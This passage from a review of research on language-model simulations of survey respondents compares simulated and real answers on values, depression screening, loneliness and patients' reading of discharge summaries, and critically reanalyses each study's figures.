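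These ratios are probably too high, because the human shares came from the full surveys and the simulated shares from only about 100 simulated people per question. Even if a simulation were perfect and the true share choosing an answer were 20% in each of seven groups, sampling 14 simulated people per group would typically put nearly 30 points between the highest and lowest groups by chance. But some gaps are too large to be due to chance. On a World Values Survey question about whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone, real education groups differed by less than 5 points, while the simulated groups differed by 74 (95% interval: 60 to 86).

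Sampling noise has the opposite effect in *Population Fidelity*. The real groups have roughly 40 people each on average, so some of the distance between them is due to chance. Probabilities read directly from a model contain no such noise, so the comparison makes the model seem to flatten group differences more than it does. The tests with sampled answers are fairer because they drew one simulated answer for each real person. Of those 28 tests, 22 still showed flattening.

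*Answering the persona, not the person* gives the best evidence of exaggeration, because it compares 14,000 people with 14,000 simulations built from their own profiles. Across its 15 questions, the profile explained 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Typical differences between profiles were therefore about 1.8 and 1.6 times as large as in real life. On whether children should learn obedience, each model's answers varied more with the profile alone than real people's answers varied in total.

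The same data show that one model can exaggerate some differences and flatten others. The table divides the explained variance among the parts of the profile, again as a fraction of the total human variance. The division is approximate because the attributes are correlated.

| Part of the profile | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
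| Other circumstances, such as age, income and health | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

GPT-5-mini understated the differences between countries but exaggerated the differences between people with different personal values. Those values explained almost five times as much variance in its answers as in people's. Whether the model appears to flatten or exaggerate differences therefore depends on which groups a researcher compares.

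The content of the profiles may therefore explain some of the remaining disagreement. Chen and colleagues' most extreme results concern political views, which are already close to attitudes, while the profiles in *Population Fidelity* contained no political views or personal values. But this does not explain why Chen and colleagues found the effect of education so exaggerated, when *Population Fidelity* mostly found flattening with similar attributes from the same survey. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, and neither varied these separately.

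Pew may disagree with Wang and colleagues partly because they turned probabilities into answers differently. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 60% for group A and 40% for group B. The gap is 20 points if researchers use the probabilities directly, and it averages 20 points if they sample answers at a temperature of 1. Always taking the most likely answer widens the gap to 100 points. If the probabilities are 80% and 60%, taking the most likely answer makes everyone agree, so the gap disappears. Sampling at any ordinary temperature has a similar effect when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. This could explain why Smith found both exaggerated group differences and nearly universal answers among Pew's twins. Pew and Wang and colleagues also used different models and questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

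In *Population Fidelity*, models that exaggerated group differences mostly put them between the wrong groups. Only one of the nine tests with exaggerated differences had a correlation above 0.1 between the real and simulated distances between groups. In the European data, by contrast, the simulated differences were close to the right size along the pattern that best predicts real people's answers, about 15% too large for Gemini and 9% too small for GPT-5-mini. But a rough calculation from the averages suggests that less than half of the variance explained by the profile followed that pattern.

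### Caricature and the pull towards the group average

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a test for simulations that overstate a group's traits and miss individual differences. They call a simulation a caricature if it can be distinguished from what the model writes on the same topic without a persona (individuation) and emphasises the persona's supposed traits at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). For example, a simulated 70-year-old who mentions retirement and sore joints in every answer would meet both conditions. They found that GPT-4's free-text simulations of political and marginalised groups, and its simulations on general, uncontroversial topics, were especially prone to caricature. Because the test compares the model's texts with one another, it can't show how much the real groups differ.

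In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 questions about values for each of 1,000 World Values Survey participants, then compared the simulations with real people. In one condition, the prompt included the person's demographic profile. In another, the model received a chat about careers or investments that mentioned the same facts in passing. GPT-5 wrote the person's side of the chat from the profile.

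The table gives the spread within groups and the distance between groups as ratios to the human figures, so 1 is correct. The spread is a standard deviation. The last two columns estimate how much of the variance the group would explain in the model's answers if it explained 10% among real people:

Share = r / (9 + r), where r = (distance ratio / spread ratio)²

| Model | Spread within groups: profile | Spread within groups: chat | Distance between groups: profile | Distance between groups: chat | Estimated share: profile | Estimated share: chat |
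|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 8% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.75 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 1.40 | 0.47 | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.10 | 42% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 24% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1.40 | 0.94 | 40% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 25% | 13% |

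The shares are rough, because the ratios are averages over six attributes and the distances are not variances, but they still show that the models behave differently. With a profile, four models produced larger differences between groups and less spread within them. GPT-5.1 made the groups slightly more alike but reduced the spread within them so much that group membership would explain about 25% of the variance instead of 10%. Llama-3.1-8B reduced the differences between groups and the spread within them by similar amounts.

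Zhong and colleagues also counted how often the simulated answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. With a profile, this was true for 81% of people simulated by GPT-5.1 and 83% of those simulated by Qwen2.5-72B, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen members of the same group. A model could also score high without stereotyping if it ignored the profile and gave everyone the most ordinary answers, so the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times for comparison. For five of the seven models, the pull toward the group's typical answers was stronger with the real labels than chance would explain on all six attributes.

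When models received the profile through a chat, the proportion of people pulled towards their group fell in every model, from 66% to 44% on average, and so did the differences between groups. Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversation partly reverses stereotyping. But the spread within groups shrank further in six of the seven models, and the average distance from the group's typical answers also fell in five. For Qwen2.5-72B, the groups moved closer together, while the estimated share of variance explained by group rose from 42% to 47%.

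Moving away from the group average did not bring the models' answers closer to the person's own. For five models, the correlation with the person's answers was lower after a chat on either topic than with a plain profile. This is unsurprising, since GPT-5 had invented everything in the chats except the demographic facts. Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with 80 real chatbot conversations, and in three of four models the answers again moved away from the group averages. That test did not measure whether the answers came closer to the users' own values.

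The length of the chat mattered for some models. GPT-5.1 pulled about 80% of people towards their group after one or three turns, much as with a plain profile, but only 24% after five. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figure was still 73% after five turns. A short introductory conversation may therefore be no better than a list of attributes at preventing this pull.

### Possible causes

Instruction tuning may be one reason models exaggerate differences between groups. The direct evidence is the comparison described earlier, which covered only three pairs of models and one economic survey. The base models understated group differences, and their instruction-tuned versions exaggerated them. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of instruction tuning, makes a model's output less varied. This can explain why simulated people within a group become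 too similar, but it does not by itself explain why differences between groups grow.

An experiment in *Population Fidelity* shows that further training can make the amount of variation between simulated groups less accurate. The researchers trained six models on typical German or Mexican answers to other survey questions. They scored the variation between groups from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning the same amount as in the survey. The median score within Germany fell from 0.75 to 0.50 after the German training, and the median within Mexico fell from 0.62 to 0.42 after the Mexican training. The models hardly improved at identifying which groups differed. This training was specialized, so the experiment doesn't show what ordinary instruction tuning does.

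There is stronger evidence that the spread is missing because models' answers are more concentrated than people's. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the most common option received about 46% of each model's answers on average, compared with 30% of people's. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again restored little of the variety. The variation between its repeated answers was only 12% as large as the variation in real people's answers that their profiles didn't explain.

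Concentration can't be the whole explanation. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, and most of that extra variation followed the profile. Chen and colleagues also asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still relied too heavily on demographics when it gave this full distribution. On the American survey, the median excess in the share of variation explained by the group was 10 points with this method, compared with 8 points for single answers.

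A third possible explanation is that models give too much weight to attributes whose meaning is close to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, the importance a person placed on caring for nature accounted for 62% of the variance that the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's. Country mattered more in people's answers than in the model's, though a country's name has no obvious connection to opinions on climate change. In the experiment that withheld the three most influential attributes, the variance explained by the profile fell by about half. This supports the explanation by showing that the model depended on those attributes, but it doesn't show that similarity of meaning was the reason.

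Demographic labels also seem to affect larger models more. When Zhong and colleagues gave models a profile, the distance between groups was 0.52 times the human level in the small Llama model and 1.03 times in the large one. In the Qwen models, it rose from 1.40 times in the smaller to 1.46 in the larger. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied on demographics more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues found such severe flattening in small models. A stronger effect can make a model more accurate if it understates group differences, but less accurate if it already overstates them.

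Chen and colleagues suggest that models match a profile to a stereotyped "typical" answer learned from text. Zhong and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that GPT-5.1's answers for two age groups differed more when the groups were further apart in age. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten pairs of age groups, and real values may also differ more between people born further apart. Testing this explanation would require comparing the simulated differences with both how people write about each group and the group's own answers, which none of these studies did.

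## Simulated depression scores checked against national health data

The PHQ-8 asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of eight symptoms of depression, such as low mood, poor sleep or tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 24, and a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) has included these questions for large samples of American adults since 2005. Researchers can use its weighted data to calculate average scores for groups such as low-income adults or Black adults, then compare simulated scores with them.

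*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) used these data to audit four low-cost models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7. The profiles combined five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses into 120 cohorts. Each model answered 30 times per cohort under each of two framings, giving 28,800 responses in total. The clinical framing listed the profile as a clinician would enter it in a form. The first-person framing stated it as a self-description, such as "I make less than $35,000 a year and I am on Medicaid" (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes). In both, Keough instructed the models to give statistically likely answers for that group in the US population and to return only numbers.

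### Too high in every group

Half of the personas were transgender, versus under 1% of American adults, and NHANES does not record gender identity. Keough therefore compared only the 14,400 responses for cisgender personas with the NHANES data.

| Group | Real average | Simulated average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | +4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | +3.77 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | +3.92 |
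| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | +3.96 |
| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 | +4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 | +3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | +5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | +3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | +2.75 |

The simulated scores were too high in every group, by 2.8 to 5.5 points, and this was true of each model. Overall, 18.2% of the simulated patients screened positive, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

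The distribution also had the wrong shape. About 77% of real adults score 4 or below and 15% score 5 to 9, but 55% of the simulated scores fell between 5 and 9. About 0.6% of real adults have severe scores of 20 or more, which would be roughly 86 people in a sample of 14,400, but the simulation produced no scores that high.

A model can get the share of positive screens nearly right while getting most scores wrong. DeepSeek-V3 had the most realistic share, 9.4%, although its average score was 4.8 points too high. This happened because 87% of its scores were between 5 and 9, just below the threshold for a positive screen.

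Keough repeated one description 30 times and never asked for 30 different people, so the narrow range may be partly due to the prompt. These results are therefore not a test of how much people within a group vary.

### Income, gender and race

The same four models exaggerated some group differences and failed to reproduce others. The table shows the gaps in average scores and the ratio of each simulated gap to the real one.

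| Gap | Real adults | Simulated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 | 2.4 |
| Low income and on Medicaid, minus high income | +3.29 | +4.75 | 1.4 |
| Women minus men | +0.94 | +0.84 | 0.9 |
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 | −0.4 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 | −0.1 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 | 1.4 |

Nearly half of the excess in the income gap arises because the low-income personas included Medicaid coverage, while the main reference group included all adults near or below the poverty line. Real low-income adults on Medicaid have more symptoms than those who are not, with an average score of 5.52. When the low-income personas are compared with adults on Medicaid, their error falls from 5.5 points to 4.2, about the same as for the other groups.

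The simulated gap between women and men was almost right, even though both averages were about 4 points too high. Averaged across models, the gap between Black and White adults disappeared. Its 95% interval, −0.27 to +0.01, includes zero and is clearly below the real gap of +0.33. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini kept about two thirds of the gap, while Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 reversed it. Keough warns that anyone who looked for racial disparities in such a simulated population could wrongly conclude that there were none.

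However, the comparison by race does not account for income differences. The audit gave Black and White personas the same mix of incomes, although real incomes differ by race. Keough acknowledges that the personas' mix differs from the population's but still compares the simulated gap with the unadjusted real one. Low-income adults score 2.02 points higher than high-income adults, so if one group's low-income share were 16 percentage points larger and its high-income share 16 points smaller, that alone would produce a gap of about 0.33. The simulated gap may therefore be close to the real gap between Black and White adults with equal incomes. Checking this would require NHANES averages for each race within each income level.

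### How much depends on the reference group

The size of the overall error depends heavily on which real people serve as the reference. The simulated average for cisgender personas was 6.99.

| Real people | Average PHQ-8 score | Excess in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2005–2018 | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| US adults, 2021–2023 | 3.97 | 3.02 |
| Primary care patients | 4.58 to 5.64 | 1.35 to 2.41 |
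| American internet panel | 6.38 | 0.61 |

Keough's main comparison uses data from 2005 to 2018, but reported depression has become more common since then. Using the 2021–2023 data instead reduces every group's error by about a point, though some error remains in each group. Part of the rise in reported depression may come from a change in method, because interviewers asked the questions until 2020 and later participants answered on a computer. People admit to stigmatised symptoms more readily without an interviewer. The models' answers resemble written self-report, so the main comparison probably overstates their error.

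The prompt also described the respondent as a "Standardized Patient", and patients have more symptoms than the general public. When the simulated scores are compared with those of primary care patients, between a third and 60% of the error remains, though Keough had to reconstruct the patients' average from published figures for subgroups. The simulated scores are closest to those of the internet panel, but its members volunteered, and such panels tend to report more depression than the population does. Even a comparison with this panel doesn't account for the narrow range of some models' scores. DeepSeek-V3's scores had a standard deviation of 1.65, compared with 3.94 among real adults.

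Keough named the PHQ-8 in the prompts but did not include its questions, so the scores also depend on how well each model had learned the questionnaire. In a later check, all four models listed the eight symptoms in the standard order on all 40 attempts. They had evidently learned the questionnaire, but including its exact wording might still have changed their answers.

### Why subtracting the error is not enough

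If a group's scores are 4 points too high, a researcher could simply subtract 4. That would correct the average but leave the relations between symptoms as they were. Keough measured these relations by correlating the eight symptoms within each group, then calculated how far apart two groups' correlations were:

Distance = √ Σ (r_A − r_B)²

Here r_A and r_B are the correlations between the same two symptoms in groups A and B, and the sum covers the whole 8-by-8 table. With severity held equal, the distance between low-income and high-income personas was 0.80, so a typical correlation differed by about 0.11. Random regrouping rarely produced a distance above 0.19. Transgender and cisgender personas were 0.41 to 0.54 apart, and racial groups were only 0.17 to 0.21 apart, barely more than chance.

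Symptoms might also go together differently in real income groups, but Keough did not calculate the same distances for NHANES. A separate test, which does include real people, checks whether a single factor, which could be called overall depression, explains the correlations between symptoms. It explains them well in NHANES, with a typical leftover correlation of 0.04, but the leftover was 0.09 to 0.13 in the simulated groups. Some of that comes from mixing four models, since most groups fitted acceptably when Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 were each analysed separately.

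Separate corrections for race, income and gender do not add up exactly either. High-income cisgender men scored 0.46 points higher than the sum of the separate effects predicts, and high-income transgender women scored 0.39 points lower. These differences are small compared with an error of 4 points, so adding up the corrections would still remove most of the error in the averages. A researcher would need new corrections for every model, because the effect of each attribute varied widely between models. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also found, using NHANES data, that real answers can correct a model's population estimates.

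No public national data are available to check the simulated scores for transgender people. Simulated transgender women averaged 10.1, compared with 7.4 for cisgender women, and simulated transgender men averaged 9.9, compared with 6.6 for cisgender men. The gap between transgender and cisgender scores ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini-3-Flash, so the models cannot all be right. Another federal survey asked about both depression and gender identity in 2022, but no public file contains both sets of answers, and the survey dropped the gender identity questions in 2025. Smaller studies often recruit through clinics and advocacy groups, which probably reach people in greater distress than transgender people overall.

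### When the same patient gets a different score

Two responses to the same prompt fell into different severity bands (0–4, 5–9, 10–14, 15–19 and 20–24) 35% of the time in the clinical framing and 32% in the first-person framing. In more than half of these cases, only one of the two scores reached 10, the cutoff for screening positive, so about one in five of all pairs had different screening results.

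Whether this is a fault depends on what a response represents. If each one represents a different person with the same profile, the responses ought to differ. The chance that two randomly chosen adults are in different bands is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

1 − (0.771² + 0.154² + …) ≈ 0.38

By that standard, a third is not too much, but it is a serious problem when someone records a single response as the described patient's score, as might happen in a training tool or a clinical record.

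Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this. In a follow-up with twelve cohorts, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreements from 37% to under 2%, but GLM-4.7's only from 41% to 38%. Where the answers did become stable, they hid the uncertainty. In 15 of 48 combinations of model and cohort, between 20% and 80% of responses at the ordinary temperature had screened positive. At temperature zero, most of those 15 gave answers mainly or entirely on one side of the screening cutoff.

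The framing mattered much less. The clinical version raised scores by 0.32 points on average, with the largest effect in DeepSeek-V3 (0.74) and no detectable effect in GPT-4o-mini. Keough collected the two versions twelve days apart and asked for a longer list of trauma symptoms in the clinical one, so even this small effect may not come from the framing.

### Plausible patients in an implausible population

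A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest. Keough therefore checked whether at least one of these two symptoms scored 2 or higher in the 9,590 responses with totals of 10 or more. This was true of 97.3% of them.

Responses can pass the rule even when the population's depression rate is wrong, because the rule applies only to the symptoms within one response. Suppose a model returned the same convincing case of moderate depression for every person in a town. Each case would pass, but the town's depression rate would be 100%. Checking more cases against the rule would not reveal the error, which is in how often such cases occur.

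The rule is also easy to pass. When Keough kept each total but redrew the symptom scores at random from the model's usual answers, about 90% still passed. GLM-4.7's original answers passed no more often than its randomized ones. No clinicians reviewed the responses, so the audit cannot show whether an expert would find them convincing. The section on clinicians' ratings covers a stricter test from *The Average Patient* (2026), which compares simulated patients' symptoms with those of NHANES participants who have the same total.

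### Errors with a profile and errors caused by one

The differences between simulated groups in Keough's audit come from the labels, because nothing else in the prompts varied systematically. But because every prompt contained a profile, the audit cannot show whether the profiles caused the general inflation, or whether they moved the scores closer to or further from the real ones.

Some of the inflation probably occurs even without a demographic profile. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) had four models from 2024 answer the PHQ-9 as "a random member of the public". With all nine questions in one prompt, their average scores ranged from 5.6 (GPT-4o-mini, which Keough also tested) to 11.2, while the German general population averages about 3.

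GPT-4o-mini's average score rose to 17.5 when O'Malley asked each question in a separate prompt. Showing the questions together may let the model recognise a depression test and give more socially desirable answers, but O'Malley notes that a longer prompt could change the answers for other reasons. Whatever the cause, a questionnaire's format can affect scores far more than Keough's two framings did.

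*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) did include the missing baseline. Three models answered three questions about loneliness in the role of an adult in France, Italy, Poland or Sweden, with total scores from 3 to 9. One prompt gave an age group, either 18 to 34 or 65 and over, and the other left out the age but was otherwise identical. In a 2022 survey, younger adults were lonelier than older adults in all four countries, by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

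The table shows how far the simulated averages were from the real ones, as a mean over the two age groups.

| Country | Mistral Small 4: no age | Mistral Small 4: age | DeepSeek V4 Flash: no age | DeepSeek V4 Flash: age | GPT-5.6 Terra: no age | GPT-5.6 Terra: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Italy | 0.45 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
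| Poland | 0.55 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Sweden | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

In every country, adding the age made Mistral less accurate and DeepSeek more accurate. Terra improved only in Sweden. Without an age, a model gives one average for both groups, so its error is at least half the real gap, which is 0.50 in France. A model given the age should be able to get below that minimum, but only Terra did, in Sweden.

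Mistral and Terra erred mainly by making older people too lonely. Mistral gave French people over 65 an average of 6.0, compared with 4.1 in the survey. Mistral reversed the age gap in three countries and Terra in two. The errors fit the stereotype of lonely old age, although Li and colleagues point out that their experiment can't identify the cause.

Terra has information about how scores differ by age, but its simulated answers understate the difference. When the researchers asked it to estimate each age group's distribution of scores directly, it put younger French adults 0.95 points above older ones, close to the real gap of 1.00. When it answered as individual people, the gap was only 0.23.

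### Other health measures

Income had the opposite effect in a study of life satisfaction. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries. All four understated how much life satisfaction rises with income, but exaggerated how much it falls with poor health and unemployment. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. These profiles listed income alongside health and employment, whereas Keough's had no health information and combined low income with Medicaid. A model may therefore infer poor health from low income when the profile omits health, but neither study tested this.

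Asking a model to simulate a population instead of a person does not guarantee accuracy. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write thousands of health survey records for Colorado and Mississippi, in batches of 75. For depression, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real survey was 0.01 in Colorado and 0.03 in Mississippi. If 20% of real people answered yes to a yes-or-no question, even a divergence of 0.03 would mean that the simulated share was wrong by roughly 14 to 18 percentage points.

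A demographic label may matter less when the prompt already describes the illness. *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment in which the researchers changed the patient's gender in 30 published descriptions of eating disorders and had GPT-4 rate each case in the role of a psychologist. GPT-4 rated eating disorder symptoms practically the same for men and women (5.65 and 5.61), though both ratings were so close to the maximum of 6 that a difference would have been hard to detect. It rated the men's mental quality of life slightly lower (12.8 compared with 15.1), but the researchers found no support for this difference in real patients.

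## Care history in the prompt: comparisons with patient surveys

One would expect a person's care history to predict their answers to health questions better than their age or gender does. Someone who sees a doctor every month has practice with medical language, and someone who had an abortion last year is answering questions about a recent experience. To test directly whether a model uses such facts, researchers could ask it the same question with and without the care history in an otherwise identical profile, then compare both sets of answers with real ones. Three research projects compared simulated answers with those of real survey participants, using profiles that included care history or health behaviour, but none removed only this information from the profiles.

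### Discharge summaries read by people and models

Ma and colleagues recruited 99 people through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, and asked them to imagine that they were patients. Each person read three of four discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records. The four summaries covered every combination of short or long and simple or difficult. After each summary, participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether they knew their diagnosis, and two perception questions about how clear and how difficult the text was.

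GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions in the role of patients described in profiles. The profiles combined three ages, four ethnicities, two genders, two education levels, frequent or rare doctor visits, and frequent or rare emergency room visits. These values allow 192 combinations. The researchers then compared simulated and real people who shared one attribute, such as frequent doctor visits.

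The tables show the range across the four models. The "people" columns give the split-half baseline. Modal error depends only on the most common answers, while expected distance uses all answers. Lower values are better for both.

| Factual questions | Modal error: models | Modal error: people | Expected distance: models | Expected distance: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less education | 0.66–0.91 | 0.44 | 0.76–0.93 | 0.82 |
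| More education | 0.59–0.88 | 0.36 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.75 |
| Men | 0.72–0.88 | 0.52 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.85 |
| Women | 0.66–0.91 | 0.26 | 0.78–0.94 | 0.66 |
| Rare doctor visits | 0.75–0.94 | 0.34 | 0.80–0.93 | 0.80 |
| Frequent doctor visits | 0.72–0.97 | 0.49 | 0.78–0.93 | 0.76 |
| Rare emergency visits | 0.66–0.88 | 0.32 | 0.79–0.93 | 0.79 |

| Perception questions | Modal error: models | Modal error: people | Expected distance: models | Expected distance: people |
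|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less education | 1.13–1.63 | 0.38 | 1.03–1.29 | 0.93 |
| More education | 0.75–1.25 | 0.65 | 0.85–1.24 | 0.93 |
| Men | 0.75–1.25 | 0.27 | 0.93–1.04 | 0.85 |
| Women | 0.50–1.13 | 0.59 | 0.99–1.06 | 0.98 |
| Rare doctor visits | 0.75–1.00 | 0.60 | 0.96–1.05 | 0.94 |
| Frequent doctor visits | 0.38–1.13 | 0.80 | 0.93–1.07 | 0.90 |
| Rare emergency visits | 0.63–1.13 | 0.37 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.96 |

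For every group, every model's modal error on factual questions was larger than the difference between the human halves. The same was true on perception questions, except for GPT-5.2 for women and Opus 4.6 for people who often saw a doctor. These exceptions mean little because there were only eight perception questions, so the modal error changes by 0.125 if the most common answer to one of them moves by a single option.

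Ma and colleagues conclude that models simulate factual answers more closely than perceptions, but their tables only partly support this. Expected distance was lower for factual questions in 27 of 28 comparisons, but modal error was lower in only 18, and for Sonnet 4.5 in only one of seven groups. The perception questions could also produce larger errors, since their largest possible distance was 4, compared with an average of about 2.9 for the factual ones. It is fairer to compare how far the models' average expected distance exceeded the distance between two halves of the human sample. The excess was 0.11 on perception questions and 0.09 on factual ones, which is practically no difference.

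Half of the factual questions were also unsuited to a distance measure because their answer options had no order. One question was about which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor. Sonnet 4.5 always chose option E, "all of the above", while people mostly ticked fever (A), chest pain (B) or shortness of breath (D). The modal error counts Sonnet's answer as four steps off, though E is no further from A in meaning than B is. People could also tick several boxes, whereas the models were instructed to reply with only a letter.

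### What the visits to doctors contributed

Every prompt in the main experiment contained a profile, and a side test on reasoning used one default persona for all its questions, so neither provides a baseline without a persona. The results show how well the complete profiles worked for each group, but not whether the line about doctor's visits improved the answers.

Models simulated participants who saw a doctor often about as well as those who went less often. On factual questions, the modal error for the two groups differed by at most 0.06 in any model, and the expected distance by at most 0.02. Only 23 of the 99 participants saw a doctor at least monthly. Just three visited emergency rooms frequently, too few to support useful conclusions about the patients with the most experience of urgent care.

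The tables in Ma and colleagues' paper don't support their claim that simulation was most reliable for education. Averaged over models and groups, the expected distance on factual questions was 0.87 for education, gender, doctor's visits and emergency visits alike. On perception questions, it was 1.11 for education and about 1.00 for the other three.

All four models had a lower modal error for highly educated people on factual questions. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was only 0.03, or one option on one of the 32 questions, and both were slightly closer to the less educated group on expected distance. GPT-5.2 had the largest difference, 0.19, but the less educated participants also disagreed more among themselves, which makes them harder to match.

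Given how people answered, a profile could add little. The most common answer was the same for men and women on 35 of 40 questions, and for people with more and less education on 33. A model that gave everyone the same sensible answer would therefore have matched most groups' most common answers. Even within a group, two randomly chosen people agreed on the perception questions less than 40% of the time.

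Sonnet 4.5 instead added a difference that the people did not show. As a person with little schooling, it usually rated the clarity of a summary at the second or third option and called the text "somewhat difficult", whichever summary it had read. Real participants with less education most often called three of the four summaries "very clear", and most often rated all four "somewhat easy". The gap between the two groups was largest for the short, difficult summary, where Sonnet's modal error was 1.50 for the less educated and zero for the highly educated. A hospital relying on these simulated readers would have simplified texts that such readers reported finding clear. (Whether they understood them is another matter, since the perception questions recorded only their own impression.)

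Overall, all four models also chose "I don't know" and "not provided" less often than people did. On three of the summaries, Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it could identify the medicines, the diagnosis and the side effects, while 54 to 87% of people said that the summary did not provide this information. This may partly be because models find information in a text that ordinary readers miss. On the four questions that offered these options, Sonnet 4.5's most common answer matched the most common human answer 24% of the time, compared with 83% for Opus 4.6, so the choice of model mattered far more than any attribute in the profile.

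Asking the models to reason before answering helped in one case. It cut Sonnet's Jensen-Shannon divergence on factual questions about the short, difficult summary from 0.085 to 0.029, but had almost no effect on GPT-5.2. When asked about their perceptions of the long, difficult summary, people chose the third or fourth option 23% of the time. Neither model ever chose these options, with or without reasoning.

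The human sample is another weakness. Only one of the 99 participants was 65 or older, whereas a third of the profiles in an even grid describe a 65-year-old. The participants were also not patients leaving hospital, who may be in pain or under stress when they read such a text. The study used only one summary of each type, which is too few to separate the effect of length or difficulty from the effect of that particular text.

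### From 97% for men and 44% for women to almost no gap

Earlier versions of this research reported much larger differences. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 with prompts that gave one attribute at a time, such as being female or having no college degree. The table shows how often the simulated answers matched those of the corresponding people.

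| Attribute in the prompt | Factual questions | Perception questions |
|---|---|---|
| Less education | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| More education | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Male | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Female | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Rare doctor visits | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Frequent doctor visits | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Rare emergency visits | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Frequent emergency visits | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Random guessing | 0.28 | 0.27 |

*Simulating the Patient's Perspective* (2025), the version submitted to a journal in December 2025, describes the same figures in its abstract as 97% "accuracy" for male personas and 44% for female ones. The word "accuracy" is misleading because the figures measure agreement with people's answers, not whether those answers were correct. If most men wrongly said that a summary gave no diagnosis, a simulated man who said the same would count as a match.

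The abstract also says that including the frequency of emergency visits made performance worse. In the January experiment, though, visits were the only attribute in the prompts, so it didn't test adding them to an existing profile. A poor match there doesn't show that the same words would harm a prompt that already gives age and education. The figure for frequent emergency visitors is also based on only three people. The January abstract's statement that performance fell below chance with extra information is unsupported too, since every result for visits is above random guessing.

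By the time the study appeared in October 2026, the gender gap on factual questions had nearly disappeared. Men and women differed by at most 0.13 on modal error and 0.04 on expected distance, and the direction of the difference varied between models.

Most of the earlier gap must come from GPT-4 giving different answers when the prompt mentioned a woman, rather than from real differences between men and women. The match rates look like counts of the 32 factual questions, with 31 matches for men (0.97) and 14 for women (0.44). The published version appears to use the same survey, since the participants' ages and education are nearly identical. In that version, men's and women's most common answers differed on only five questions. If GPT-4 had given the same answers for men and women, 31 matches for men would have meant at least 26 for women.

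Between the versions, newer models replaced GPT-4, the prompt gave six attributes together, and the main measures gave credit for near misses. Any single label may also have less influence when five other attributes accompany it. Because these changes came at once, comparing the versions cannot show which change closed the gap. The January version also lists 58 men and 35 women, while the published one lists 58 women and 35 men, and this discrepancy is unexplained. If the labels in the earlier analysis were reversed as well, that analysis compared male personas with women's answers.

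### Reproductive history and abortion stigma

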